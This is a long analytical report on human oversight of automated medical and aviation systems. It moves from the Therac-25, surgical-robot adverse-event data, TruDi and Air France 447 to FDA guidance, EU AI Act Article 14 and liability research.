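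On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator was entering a prescription for a man who had had a tumour removed from his back. She typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, noticed, and corrected it within seconds. The radiotherapy machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and its software missed changes made during that time, so some settings were for one mode and some for the other. The screen still showed that the settings matched and the beam was ready. She started the treatment. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units out of the 202 she had requested. She pressed "P", for proceed, and the same thing happened again.

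The patient had felt heat and something like an electric shock, and he was getting up from the table when the second burst of radiation hit him. The operator sat outside the shielded room and could monitor him only by video and intercom, but that day the video display was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second, instead of the prescribed 180. He died of complications five months later.

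Pressing "P" was reasonable because the screen indicated too little radiation and the machine treated the fault as a minor pause. According to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the same article, the manual did not explain the malfunction codes, and operators could press "P" five times before the machine required a full reset. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator who treated each one as a possible overdose would have halted dozens of treatments on such a day, almost always unnecessarily. One operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to the messages. Her instructors had told her about so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

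Three weeks after the first Tyler accident, the same operator made the same correction at the same speed, and the fault recurred. This time the intercom worked, so she heard a loud noise and then the patient moaning, and she ran in to him. But the first burst had already damaged his brain, and he died of the injury three weeks later.

The two accidents are nearly an experiment on what better information can achieve. A working intercom probably spared the second man a second burst, but it could not have prevented the first. According to Leveson and Turner, the machine's own interlock cut the beam after 0.3 seconds, so once the operator had started the treatment, she could not have stopped that burst, however alert she was.

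AECL's reassurances hindered the accident reviews that should have protected later patients. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the failure. It modified the machines and told hospitals that they were now safer by "at least five orders of magnitude". When a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns that December, the hospital staff ruled out the machine partly because of this claim. Canadian regulators asked AECL to make dose-rate faults end the treatment altogether, but the company instead cut the number of permitted retries from five to three.

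Fritz Hager, the Tyler hospital's physicist, found the fault with the operator's help, by practising her corrections until he could type them fast enough. An AECL engineer had failed to reproduce it because he typed too slowly. The operator had triggered it because she was a skilled typist, and a beginner might never have done so.

The best evidence that the Therac-25's missing hardware interlocks mattered comes from Chicago, where a physicist noticed that a Therac-20 kept blowing fuses whenever a new class of students began to use it. He traced the problem to the same programming error that had killed patients on the Therac-25. The students triggered the error by making unusual mistakes and correcting them in unusual ways, but the Therac-20's hardware kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use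 hardware backups, software often controls them.

### US reports on surgical robots

The FDA collects reports of suspected problems with medical devices in a public database, MAUDE. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, wrote software to extract the reports on robots for minimally invasive surgery and checked its results by hand. They found 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013, when US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions without a reported injury. The other 1,028 had no clear type.

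| Malfunction (a report can appear in more than one row) | Reports | Of which injuries | Of which deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 |
| Electrical arcing or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 193 | 0 |
| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 52 | 2 |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 |
| Loss or blurring of the video image | 275 | 18 | 0 |
| Other, such as damaged cables | 5,092 | 55 | 1 |

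The "unintended operation" category includes instruments that moved without a command or would not stop, but also instruments that the robot failed to recognise or that did not work at all. The number of uncontrolled movements must therefore be lower than the category's total of 1,078, perhaps much lower.

System errors and video failures were less alarming but interrupted operations more often. Together they accounted for 462 of the 780 cases in which surgeons stopped using the robot and finished by another method. These robots were teleoperated, so one that shut down usually stopped moving, and the surgeon had to finish the operation with whatever skill she had without it. In another 1,019 reports, staff caught the malfunction before the operation began, and nearly all of these operations went ahead with the robot on the same day.

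In one reported chest operation, an electronic component failed and the robot entered an error state from which it could not recover. The surgeon carried on by moving the camera by hand instead of converting to another method. The operation took a very long time, the gas that keeps the operating space open leaked away, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues also point to inadequate training in handling such failures. The surgeon had time and could have stopped using the robot, so the missing condition seems to have been judgement, though the report does not show whether converting would have prevented the injury.

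Reports on robot-assisted hip replacement are also mostly about hardware. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, counted 546 events between 2017 and 2021, of which 304 were hardware failures during the operation. Everyone in the room notices when a robot stops working, but a registration error of two millimetres may go unreported because the surgeon never notices it.

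Hsieh and Huang (2025), in *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery*, found 66,651 reports on da Vinci robots from January 2015 to June 2025. The reports included 55.2 injuries, 3.1 deaths and 21.8 conversions to another method per 100,000 operations.

### Why the reports give no rates and seldom a cause

The two analyses may not be comparable, because the earlier one counted only US operations, while the 15.9 million operations in the newer one seem to include those in other countries, from which fewer problems may reach a US database. Dividing the earlier totals by the number of operations gives about 80 injuries and 8 deaths per 100,000, so the rate of reported deaths seems to have fallen by more than half, but the difference in which operations were counted could explain the entire apparent improvement.

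The number of reports also depends on how willing people are to file them. Alemzadeh and colleagues found that annual reports rose about 32-fold between 2006 and 2013, while operations rose tenfold. Yet injuries and deaths per operation stayed roughly constant from 2007. In 2012 the manufacturer changed how it reported broken instrument cables, and in early 2013 the FDA and the press raised concerns about robotic surgery. Hospitals that published their own failure records found malfunctions in an average of 3% of operations, about six times the rate in the database.

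Such hospital records can give a true failure rate because they include both the failures and the operations that went smoothly. Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani (2025), in *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system*, pooled studies of this kind and concluded that injuries from malfunctions are uncommon, but noted that data on how often the robots fail remain limited.

Comparisons between machines have similar problems. Hsieh and Huang found that the da Vinci SP, which operates through a single incision, had 29.9 times the reported injury rate of the more common X and Xi models but only 6.2 times the death rate. The SP may be more dangerous, or surgeons may use it on more difficult patients. Manufacturers may also watch a newer machine more closely. Closer reporting would inflate the injury count more than the death count, because deaths are harder to overlook. The figures fit that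 explanation but don't prove it.

The causes of incidents are just as hard to establish. Alemzadeh and colleagues read 86 death reports from 2000 to 2012. Reporters attributed 43 deaths to the inherent risks of surgery, ten to the patient's history and six to mistakes by the surgeon or staff, and gave no usable information about the other 27. Among 410 injury reports, 254 involved a malfunction and 29 a mistake by the surgeon or staff. These counts are not a reliable measure of how often robots and people cause injuries, because manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of all the reports and are less likely to hear about a surgeon's mistake than about a broken instrument.

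The reports also leave out most errors that overseers catch, because a surgeon who corrects a drifting instrument in time has no injury to report and often no malfunction.

### TruDi: a navigation system with AI added

Sinus surgeons work close to the brain and to the carotid arteries, which supply it with blood. Thin bone hides these arteries from the camera. The TruDi navigation system tracks the surgeon's instrument and displays its position inside the patient's head. In 2021 the company Acclarent announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi, which identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses.

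*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation reprinted by Tuoi Tre News, examined the system. In the roughly three years before the change, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly occurred because the system gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. In one case spinal fluid reportedly leaked from a patient's nose, and in another the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a carotid artery.

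Both stroke patients have sued in Texas. Erin Ralph's lawyer told a judge that, according to the surgeon's own records, he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Donna Fernihough alleges that Acclarent set a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and a court order kept it from seeing the supporting documents. Acclarent denies the claims and says it only distributed the system. Its owner, Integra LifeSciences, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury.

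Integra is right that the reports cannot establish a cause, but their increase from about three a year to about 25 needs an explanation. The increase might reflect greater sales, more publicity or several reports of the same event, and nobody can calculate whether the risk rose without knowing the number of operations. The two lawsuits are also weaker evidence together than they first seem, because the same surgeon performed both operations. Anything else the operations had in common could explain the injuries equally well.

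It is also unclear what the AI did. TruDi already showed surgeons the position of their instruments before 2021, and Acclarent described the new software as identifying anatomy and planning paths. If the displayed position was wrong, the cause may have been the older tracking technology, the way the surgical team matched the scan to the patient's head, or an effect of the new software on the rest of the system. An engineer would need both versions of the software and the system's recorded data from the operations to tell which.

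If the allegations are true, the surgeons kept complete control of their instruments and could have paused for as long as they liked, but had no reason to. A surgeon can test a navigation display by touching a landmark she can see and checking that the screen shows the instrument there. This would reveal a large error but would not guarantee that the display is accurate next to an artery she can't see.

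The cause of a failure is also hard to establish for AI devices in general. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of products that use AI, but only about 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Sixteen reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed one. The company knows its monitors best, but it has the strongest interest in the answer and declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case.

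### A heart operation in Newcastle

In early 2015 Stephen Pettitt, a 69-year-old music teacher, became the first patient in the UK to have a heart valve repaired with a robot, a teleoperated da Vinci. Eastern Eye's *Heart surgeon turned down training on pioneering robot he used in operation* describes how the wall between the two upper chambers of his heart was damaged during the operation at the Freeman Hospital in Newcastle. The team had to finish with conventional open surgery, and Pettitt died days later of multiple organ failure.

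It was also the surgeon's first robotic repair of this valve. *Robotic surgery and the coroner*, an article by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, says that he had practised on the robot without supervision and had watched only four such operations. According to BBC News' *Robot surgery experts 'left theatre before end of heart operation'*, the inquest heard that he had declined training and had later told a colleague that he could have done more "dry-run training".

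As a second check, the hospital had arranged for two proctors, experts in the robot who advise surgeons during new procedures. They were in the operating theatre at the start but left partway through without telling the staff. The robot was working, but the surgeon was inexperienced with it and needed supervision. By the later part of the operation, nobody with the expertise to supervise him was there. He had full control and much more time than the Therac-25's operator, but he lacked the practice to judge how the operation was going and when to abandon the robot.

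The coroner, Karen Dilks, found that Pettitt died of complications of the operation and, "in part, because the operation was undertaken with robotic assistance", according to BBC News' *Newcastle robot surgery inquest*. She asked the hospital trust to adopt a policy on proctors. Harper's *Rise of the Robots* adds that Dilks put the risk of death from conventional surgery at only 1 to 2% and said the surgeon had been "running before he could walk".

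The coroner found that choosing the robot contributed to the patient's death because the surgeon had not mastered it. An inquest establishes how one person died, so the finding does not show how risky the robot would be with an experienced team. The case does show that a safeguard is weak when it depends on two people who can leave without anyone having to approve or even notice. The proctors' presence may also have made matters worse before they left, if the hospital or the surgeon accepted less preparation because experts would be at hand.

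### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The captain was resting and two co-pilots were at the controls. The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigators, traces the accident to ice crystals that blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The measurements temporarily disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to alternate law, a mode in which they no longer stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft.

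On Air France Flight 447, the autopilot lost the airspeed data it needed and handed control to the crew, as it was designed to do. The crew had no time to prepare and no reliable airspeed readings either. The standard procedure was to hold a known nose angle and engine power until the readings agreed again. Neither co-pilot called for it, and neither had training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. Within a minute, their inputs had taken the aircraft outside its safe flight limits.

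The pilot flying had pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, which means that the wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. DW's *Pilot error, sensors blamed* (2012) reports that the chief investigator, Alain Bouillard, said the co-pilots never understood that they were in a stall. A stall warning had sounded for most of a minute. It later stopped because holding the nose up had made the measured airspeed so low that the computer rejected the data. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the warning started again.

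According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the aircraft fell from cruising height to the sea in about four and a half minutes. That was hundreds of times longer than the Therac-25's operator had, and the pilots could have recovered the aircraft during at least the first part of the fall. They took hold of the controls almost at once but never gained effective control, so their takeover time would look excellent only if it were measured to the moment they grasped the controls. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' later simulator study had similar trouble recognising that an instrument had failed.

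A surgical robot could hand over control in much the same way. If blood covers the camera, the robot may stop because it can no longer locate the tissue, and the surgeon must take over with the same obscured view. As the robot handles ordinary conditions more reliably, a larger share of its handovers will happen at such moments.

Ice had blocked airspeed probes on flights before the crash, and those crews kept control, so the crash does not show that pilots usually fail in this situation. The investigators could establish in great detail why this crew lost control, but estimating how often crews cope also requires data from the flights that landed safely.

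### Lack of control and misjudgement

Investigators can separate a lack of control from misjudgement by asking whether the best possible overseer, in the same position with the same screen, could have prevented the harm. Even that overseer could not have stopped the first burst from the Therac-25 after pressing the key, or the first movement of a surgical instrument that starts without a command. Replacing the operator, retraining her or urging her to concentrate would change nothing in these cases, and only the design of the machine could have protected the patient.

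The same ideal overseer would probably have saved Air France 447, because the pilots had the controls and enough information to diagnose the stall, although the warning system made the diagnosis harder. She would probably also have saved Pettitt, by converting to open surgery earlier or by refusing to start without more practice. In both cases people had control and used it badly, but this was not the same as carelessness, because the airline and the hospital had not prepared them for the situations they were put in charge of.

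The second press of "P" in Tyler fits neither description well. The operator had control, since she could have prevented the second burst by not pressing the key. But an excellent operator would probably have pressed it too, because the screen showed an underdose and the room was silent. The TruDi surgeons would be in the same position if the allegations are true. An investigator who asks only whether the person could have stopped the machine will record these as human errors, and the hospital may then retrain its staff and leave a misleading display in place. Courts use other rules to decide who should pay for the injury.

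In most of the surgical cases here, people kept control, partly because nearly all surgical robots in use have been teleoperated. With robots that clip and cut by themselves, the harm would more often be complete before anyone could react. Hospitals should not take the small number of such accidents in past reports on teleoperated machines as evidence that they will be rare with autonomous ones.

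## Legal rules, liability and professional opinion

Accident investigators can conclude that nobody at the controls could have prevented an injury. But regulators must decide how to keep patients safe and courts must decide who pays for injuries, and both often make the clinician responsible. Their rules make assumptions about what she can see, judge and stop, and some of those assumptions don't fit the evidence well.

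### Surgical robots under US rules

In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on robotically assisted surgical devices. Such guidance tells manufacturers what evidence the agency would like when they apply to sell a device, but it isn't binding. The 50-page draft covers matters such as latency (the delay between the surgeon's hand and the instrument), motion control, clinical data, labelling and training, according to *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026). Surgical robots have been on sale for decades, but this appears to be the first formal guidance on them from the FDA's device centre, according to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), an article by the insurer Medmarc.

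The draft covers teleoperated systems that a qualified practitioner directly controls or supervises, Medmarc reports. It leaves out autonomous robots and remote teleoperation, in which the surgeon's console is outside the operating room, although the FDA thinks some of the recommendations may be relevant to them. Those machines are still subject to review, and the FDA has already cleared robots that mill bone or harvest hair follicles while a surgeon watches. But the maker of a more autonomous robot has no comparable document showing what evidence the agency expects.

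The two categories also overlap. A robot that places a clip while the surgeon watches is under a practitioner's supervision but acts autonomously for those few seconds. It could fall into either category, depending on how the FDA defines "autonomous".

Latency and motion control are the right things to test when every movement starts with the surgeon's hand. If the robot clips and cuts by itself, the FDA would also need to know how often surgeons notice it heading for the wrong tube and how long they take to regain control. The agency already has a way to request such evidence as human factors information, which covers how people use a device. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) lists final guidance on this information among the agency's 2026 announcements. A manufacturer could run simulated operations with planted robot errors and include the results in the human factors information it submits.

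The FDA scheduled a workshop on autonomous and remotely operated robots for 2 and 3 December 2026 to learn from users' experience and support the evaluation of benefits and risks (FDA, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities*, 2026). Terminology is one of the topics and needs attention. FDA slides define an autonomous device as one that can perform certain tasks or make decisions with limited or no human intervention. Their examples include insulin pumps that adjust the dose themselves and imaging software that helps identify abnormalities. The pump acts unless someone stops it, but the software changes nothing until a clinician acts on its output.

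The manufacturers' association AdvaMed urged the FDA in November to make the September draft guidance more risk-based and less prescriptive, according to Targeted News Service. Industry and patient groups have also asked for narrower cybersecurity requirements and for answers about animal testing and simulation, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency wants to finalise the guidance quickly. The only new draft on its priority lists concerns generative AI, so guidance on autonomous surgical robots is probably further off.

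### Whether a clinician can review the reasoning

US law exempts some clinical software from medical device regulation partly because clinicians can check its recommendations. The FDA has authority only over software functions that meet the legal definition of a medical device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A 2016 statute excludes some decision-support software from that definition. Among other conditions, the software must let health professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations rather than rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify. The FDA's final guidance of January 2026 keeps this distinction between devices and non-devices, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

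If a program recommends a lower dose of an antibiotic and lists the patient's weight, her kidney function and the guideline it applied, a pharmacist can repeat the calculation in a minute. A program that estimates a patient's risk from several hundred entries in her record could list them all, but the pharmacist still could not work out why the estimate is 34% and not 12%.

Clinicians may not review software's reasoning well even when they can see it. The trained physicians in Qazi's trial could read GPT-4o's explanations but still followed some of the errors that researchers had deliberately introduced. The legal test concerns what the software enables clinicians to do, so a manufacturer can meet it without measuring how many errors they catch.

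The FDA recognised part of this problem in the 2022 version of the guidance, which treated software for urgent decisions as a device, partly because hurried clinicians are more prone to automation bias. Giving one recommendation instead of a list of options also counted against a program. The 2026 version relaxes this second point where only one option is medically appropriate. Manufacturers no longer have to invent alternatives that no doctor would choose, but more programs can now present a single answer without FDA review, which leaves the clinician's check as the main safeguard.

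Image-reading software may move partly in the same direction. In September 2026 the FDA published a notice on exempting radiology software for detection, diagnosis and triage from premarket notification, the process by which most such software reaches the market. Exempt programs would remain medical devices, but the agency would no longer examine each one before sale. Hospitals would then have more reason to test how their own radiologists perform with a program, including on cancers the program misses.

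### Grading generative AI by autonomy and harm

Generative AI, which writes open-ended text instead of choosing from fixed outputs, is harder to fit into these rules. The FDA released a discussion paper about it in August 2026. On its page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy.

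The FDA's discussion paper grades risk by the harm that could follow from relying on a wrong output and by how independently the software acts. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) divides the second scale into four steps: information that does not direct the user, information that directs an action, supervised action, and fully autonomous action. A risk score would therefore count as less risky than a strongly worded instruction. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a program acting under a clinician's continuous supervision would be treated differently from one acting alone.

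Supervision reduces risk only to the extent that supervisors catch errors, but a program would have the same place on the FDA's two scales whether its supervisors caught most of its errors or missed most of them. The agency could correct for this by asking manufacturers to show how well clinicians supervise the product, and to grade it as autonomous if they can't show this.

The FDA acknowledges that some users, including patients and professionals, may be unable to identify incorrect outputs and may rely on them, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). It also asks whether telling a patient to "talk to your doctor" makes a program's advice any less directive. A patient may never call her doctor if the program's advice has already convinced her that her chest pain is indigestion.

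Testing every possible question to such a program is impractical, so the FDA is considering an approach modelled on how clinicians qualify. Mondaq describes two stages. The program would first undergo benchmark tests of its clinical knowledge, communication and safety. The manufacturer would then confirm its performance in realistic conditions, which could mean a randomised trial or a "shadow deployment", where the program runs on real cases without affecting care. A shadow deployment measures the program's error rate well but doesn't test how well clinicians oversee it, because they are not responding to its output.

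The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. One option is for clinicians to review a sample of real inputs and outputs, much as Doctronic plans to do in Utah.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists several questions that the FDA's paper leaves open. The FDA's paper does not specify how much evidence each level of risk calls for, or how the two scales relate to the existing device classes. It proposes no separate framework for agentic AI, which plans and carries out tasks in several steps. Mondaq adds that the FDA is particularly concerned about agentic systems whose actions end up controlling another medical device. A language model that gives instructions to a surgical robot could one day be such a system.

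According to MedTech Dive, no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. But in 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to two programs that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to approve. This status speeds up review but is not clearance. Mondaq names the programs as Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. As with marks on a scan, the radiologist can check the findings in a draft much more easily than she can notice what it omits. If she reads the whole X-ray every time, the program mainly saves her the time spent typing.

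### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has gone further than the United States by writing human oversight into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include most AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale. The oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse.

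The third paragraph requires oversight to match the system's risk, its autonomy and the setting. The manufacturer can build the measures into the machine, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | A difficulty in surgery |
|---|---|---|
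| 4(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies | Some limits appear only in rare anatomy that the manufacturer never tested |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | A surgeon who knows about the bias may still have it |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | A flat image may hide the robot's misjudgement of depth |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She cannot reverse a cut |
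| 4(e) | Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | With an artery half divided, no halted state may be safe |

The fifth paragraph applies only to systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers did not require a second check of this kind in medicine.

The list closely matches the conditions for an effective check. It covers information, judgement and the power to intervene, and another article requires hospitals and other users to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The list does not include time as a separate item, so a manufacturer might argue that a stop button satisfies clause 4(e) even if the instrument can sever a duct before anyone presses the button. A reply would have to rely on the word "effectively"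 in the first paragraph, which the Act does not define in seconds or error rates.

Clause 4(b) is unusual because it names a psychological weakness in the overseer, automation bias. The manufacturer must only enable her to stay aware of the bias and need not show that it is small. An on-screen warning might be enough to comply, although even training did not fully protect Qazi's physicians from the bias.

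Some surgical robots may fall outside the Act. It defines AI by the capacity to infer outputs from inputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A robot that follows a programmed milling path could therefore be exempt from Article 14, while a program that only labels anatomy on a screen has to comply. The robot would still have to meet the EU's rules for medical devices.

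Article 14 was due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, but amendments that entered into force in July 2026 moved the date to 2 August 2028. Systems on the market by then will generally have to comply only if the manufacturer significantly changes their design, so many hospitals will keep using machines that never had to comply with it. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, where Article 14 would apply to them only through later rules specific to those devices.

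### Green's objection to oversight duties

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, argues that such duties can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibited decisions made solely by a machine, some stressed that officials could overrule the machine, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful".

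He first argues, on empirical grounds, that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, because they defer to bad advice, reject good advice and seldom tell the two apart. He then argues that when a government relies on human oversight anyway, the presence of a human reassures the public, so an agency can adopt a flawed tool that it could not have justified without one. When the tool does harm, the agency and the vendor can point to the official who was supposed to catch the error.

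Green would reverse the burden of proof without removing people from decisions. An agency would first have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan, and reject it, before the agency adopted the tool.

Most of Green's cases come from courts, welfare offices and policing, where governments have often introduced software with little testing. Medical devices usually face more scrutiny before sale. Some studies, such as the MASAI trial of breast screening, have also measured the clinician and the software together and found good results. Green's objection applies most strongly to decision-support software that escapes review because a clinician can supposedly check it. There, as he describes, the law accepts the human check in place of evidence about the tool.

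One reply is that people in the loop do more than correct errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), list other roles, such as keeping a system going when the machine fails, explaining a decision, treating the affected person with dignity, and slowing a process down. A surgeon who doesn't improve accuracy might still fill several of these roles. Crootof, Kaminski and Price also warn legislators against adding a person to a system without deciding which role that person should fill. Green could accept all this and still object when a manufacturer presents the surgeon as a safeguard against error.

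Johann Laux offers another reply in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023). He agrees that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and finds that the AI Act gives little guidance on making oversight effective. He proposes borrowing from the way democracies constrain officials, such as by limiting overseers' terms, having several people decide together and making them justify their decisions. These measures could suit the auditing of a hospital's diagnostic software, but they would not help a surgeon who has two seconds to stop a robot.

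### Liability and the nearest human

Madeleine Clare Elish took the term "moral crumple zone" from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that a human operator who absorbs the blame for an accident protects the automated system and its makers. One of her main cases is the crash of Air France 447. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automated cockpit that had left them little practice at flying by hand.

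In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. US accident investigators found that she had been looking at her phone and that Uber had not done enough to counter the complacency that long, uneventful drives produce.

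The case only partly supports Elish. Vasquez could have watched the road, and braking was her job, so she was not blamed for something beyond her power. But a fair account must also include that Uber designed the job, and that vigilance researchers had predicted for decades that people in such a job would stop paying attention.

Medical law has traditionally directed many claims towards the doctor. Under the "learned intermediary" rule in most US states, the manufacturer of a drug or device can meet its duty to warn patients by warning the doctor. In malpractice cases, courts judge whether the doctor gave the care that a reasonable colleague would have given. Neither rule requires courts to consider whether a reasonable colleague could have caught the machine's error in the time available, although a defence lawyer can raise the point.

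However, courts can also examine the duties of parties other than the surgeon. In 2008 a man in Washington State had his prostate removed with a da Vinci robot. It was his surgeon's first such operation without a supervising expert. The man suffered serious complications and died four years later. A jury cleared the manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, but in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017) the state's supreme court ordered a new trial. It held that the company had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon, since the hospital buys the robot and decides who may use it. The court thereby recognised that an organisation can prevent errors that the person at the console can't, in this case by requiring more supervised practice.

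European law is also shifting some of the burden to manufacturers. A revised directive on product liability treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a system's technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for an injured patient to prove a defect, the court can presume one, and the manufacturer then has to rebut it. The presumption could matter in disputes like the one over TruDi, where patients cannot easily examine the software or its logs.

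Public opinion seems to lag behind such changes. In *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (2022), Jamjoom and colleagues gave 2,191 people in 78 countries five scenarios in which a patient was harmed during robotic surgery. Respondents blamed the surgeon less as the robot made more of the decisions. But some still blamed the surgeon when the robot had made every decision, and there was no consensus about who was responsible for a fully autonomous robot. The volunteers don't represent the public of any country, and assigning blame in a questionnaire differs from deciding a lawsuit. Still, the result is the most direct evidence that Elish's concern applies to surgery.

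### What mock jurors expect of a radiologist

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer surveyed 2,000 US adults to test whether a doctor looks worse in court for following a machine's advice or for overriding it. Each participant read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment recommendation, which was either standard or unusual. The patient was harmed in every case.

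When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, participants did not similarly favour doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care. Some lawyers had expected malpractice law to push doctors towards standard care whatever the AI advised, but these participants seem to have treated the AI's recommendation as a partial excuse for departing from standard care.

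In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 people to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had overlooked either a brain bleed or lung cancer.

| What jurors learned about the AI | Sided with the patient, missed bleed | Sided with the patient, missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used none | 56.3% | 65.2% |
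| It also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It also missed it, and they heard how often its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It found it, and they heard how often its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Overriding a correct alarm therefore hurt the radiologist's case more than missing the same abnormality without AI. The AI's agreement helped her little, since the small differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. A radiologist concerned about lawsuits has more to lose by dismissing an alarm than to gain from the software's agreement.

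Jurors also see an unusual sample of a radiologist's decisions. When bleeds are rare, most of the software's alarms can be false. She is then right to dismiss most of them, but only a patient whose alarm was correct has a reason to sue. Knowing the false-alarm rate made a large difference to jurors in the bleed case, but the effect in the cancer case was smaller and could have been due to chance. A hospital that records how often its software is wrong may be able to defend a reasonable override. Without such records, radiologists may start accepting alarms they believe are false, which would weaken their check on the software for reasons unrelated to their skill and lead to more unnecessary scans and biopsies.

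Real trials could produce different verdicts from these experiments, in which participants read a short description alone, without expert witnesses, cross-examination or deliberation. The radiology experiment also did not include a radiologist who followed a false alarm and harmed a healthy patient, so it shows the legal risk of overriding a correct alarm but not of following a false one.

### What professional bodies ask of doctors

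In its 2024 guidance on AI, the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline US doctors, holds physicians responsible for how they use the technology. It treats failing to apply human judgement to an AI output as a breach of professional duty. Read literally, this standard is hard to reconcile with retinal screening in which no specialist looks at the photographs.

American Medical Association policy holds that developers of autonomous AI systems are best placed to manage liability for the systems' own failures and should accept it, for example by carrying insurance. The maker of the retinal program has done so. This arrangement makes the party that could have prevented an error responsible for it, and gives the company a reason to keep testing the program after it goes on sale.

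The same principle is harder to apply when control passes back and forth during an operation. If a robot places a clip badly after the surgeon has marked the wrong spot, both contributed to the error. In a white paper on regulation, SAGES (2025) points to staplers that sense how far they have compressed the tissue and to energy devices that respond to its electrical resistance. The society argues that regulators designed the existing device classes for instruments with fixed functions, not for tools with varying degrees of autonomy. A surgeon using such a stapler may not know which part of the result came from her own decisions.

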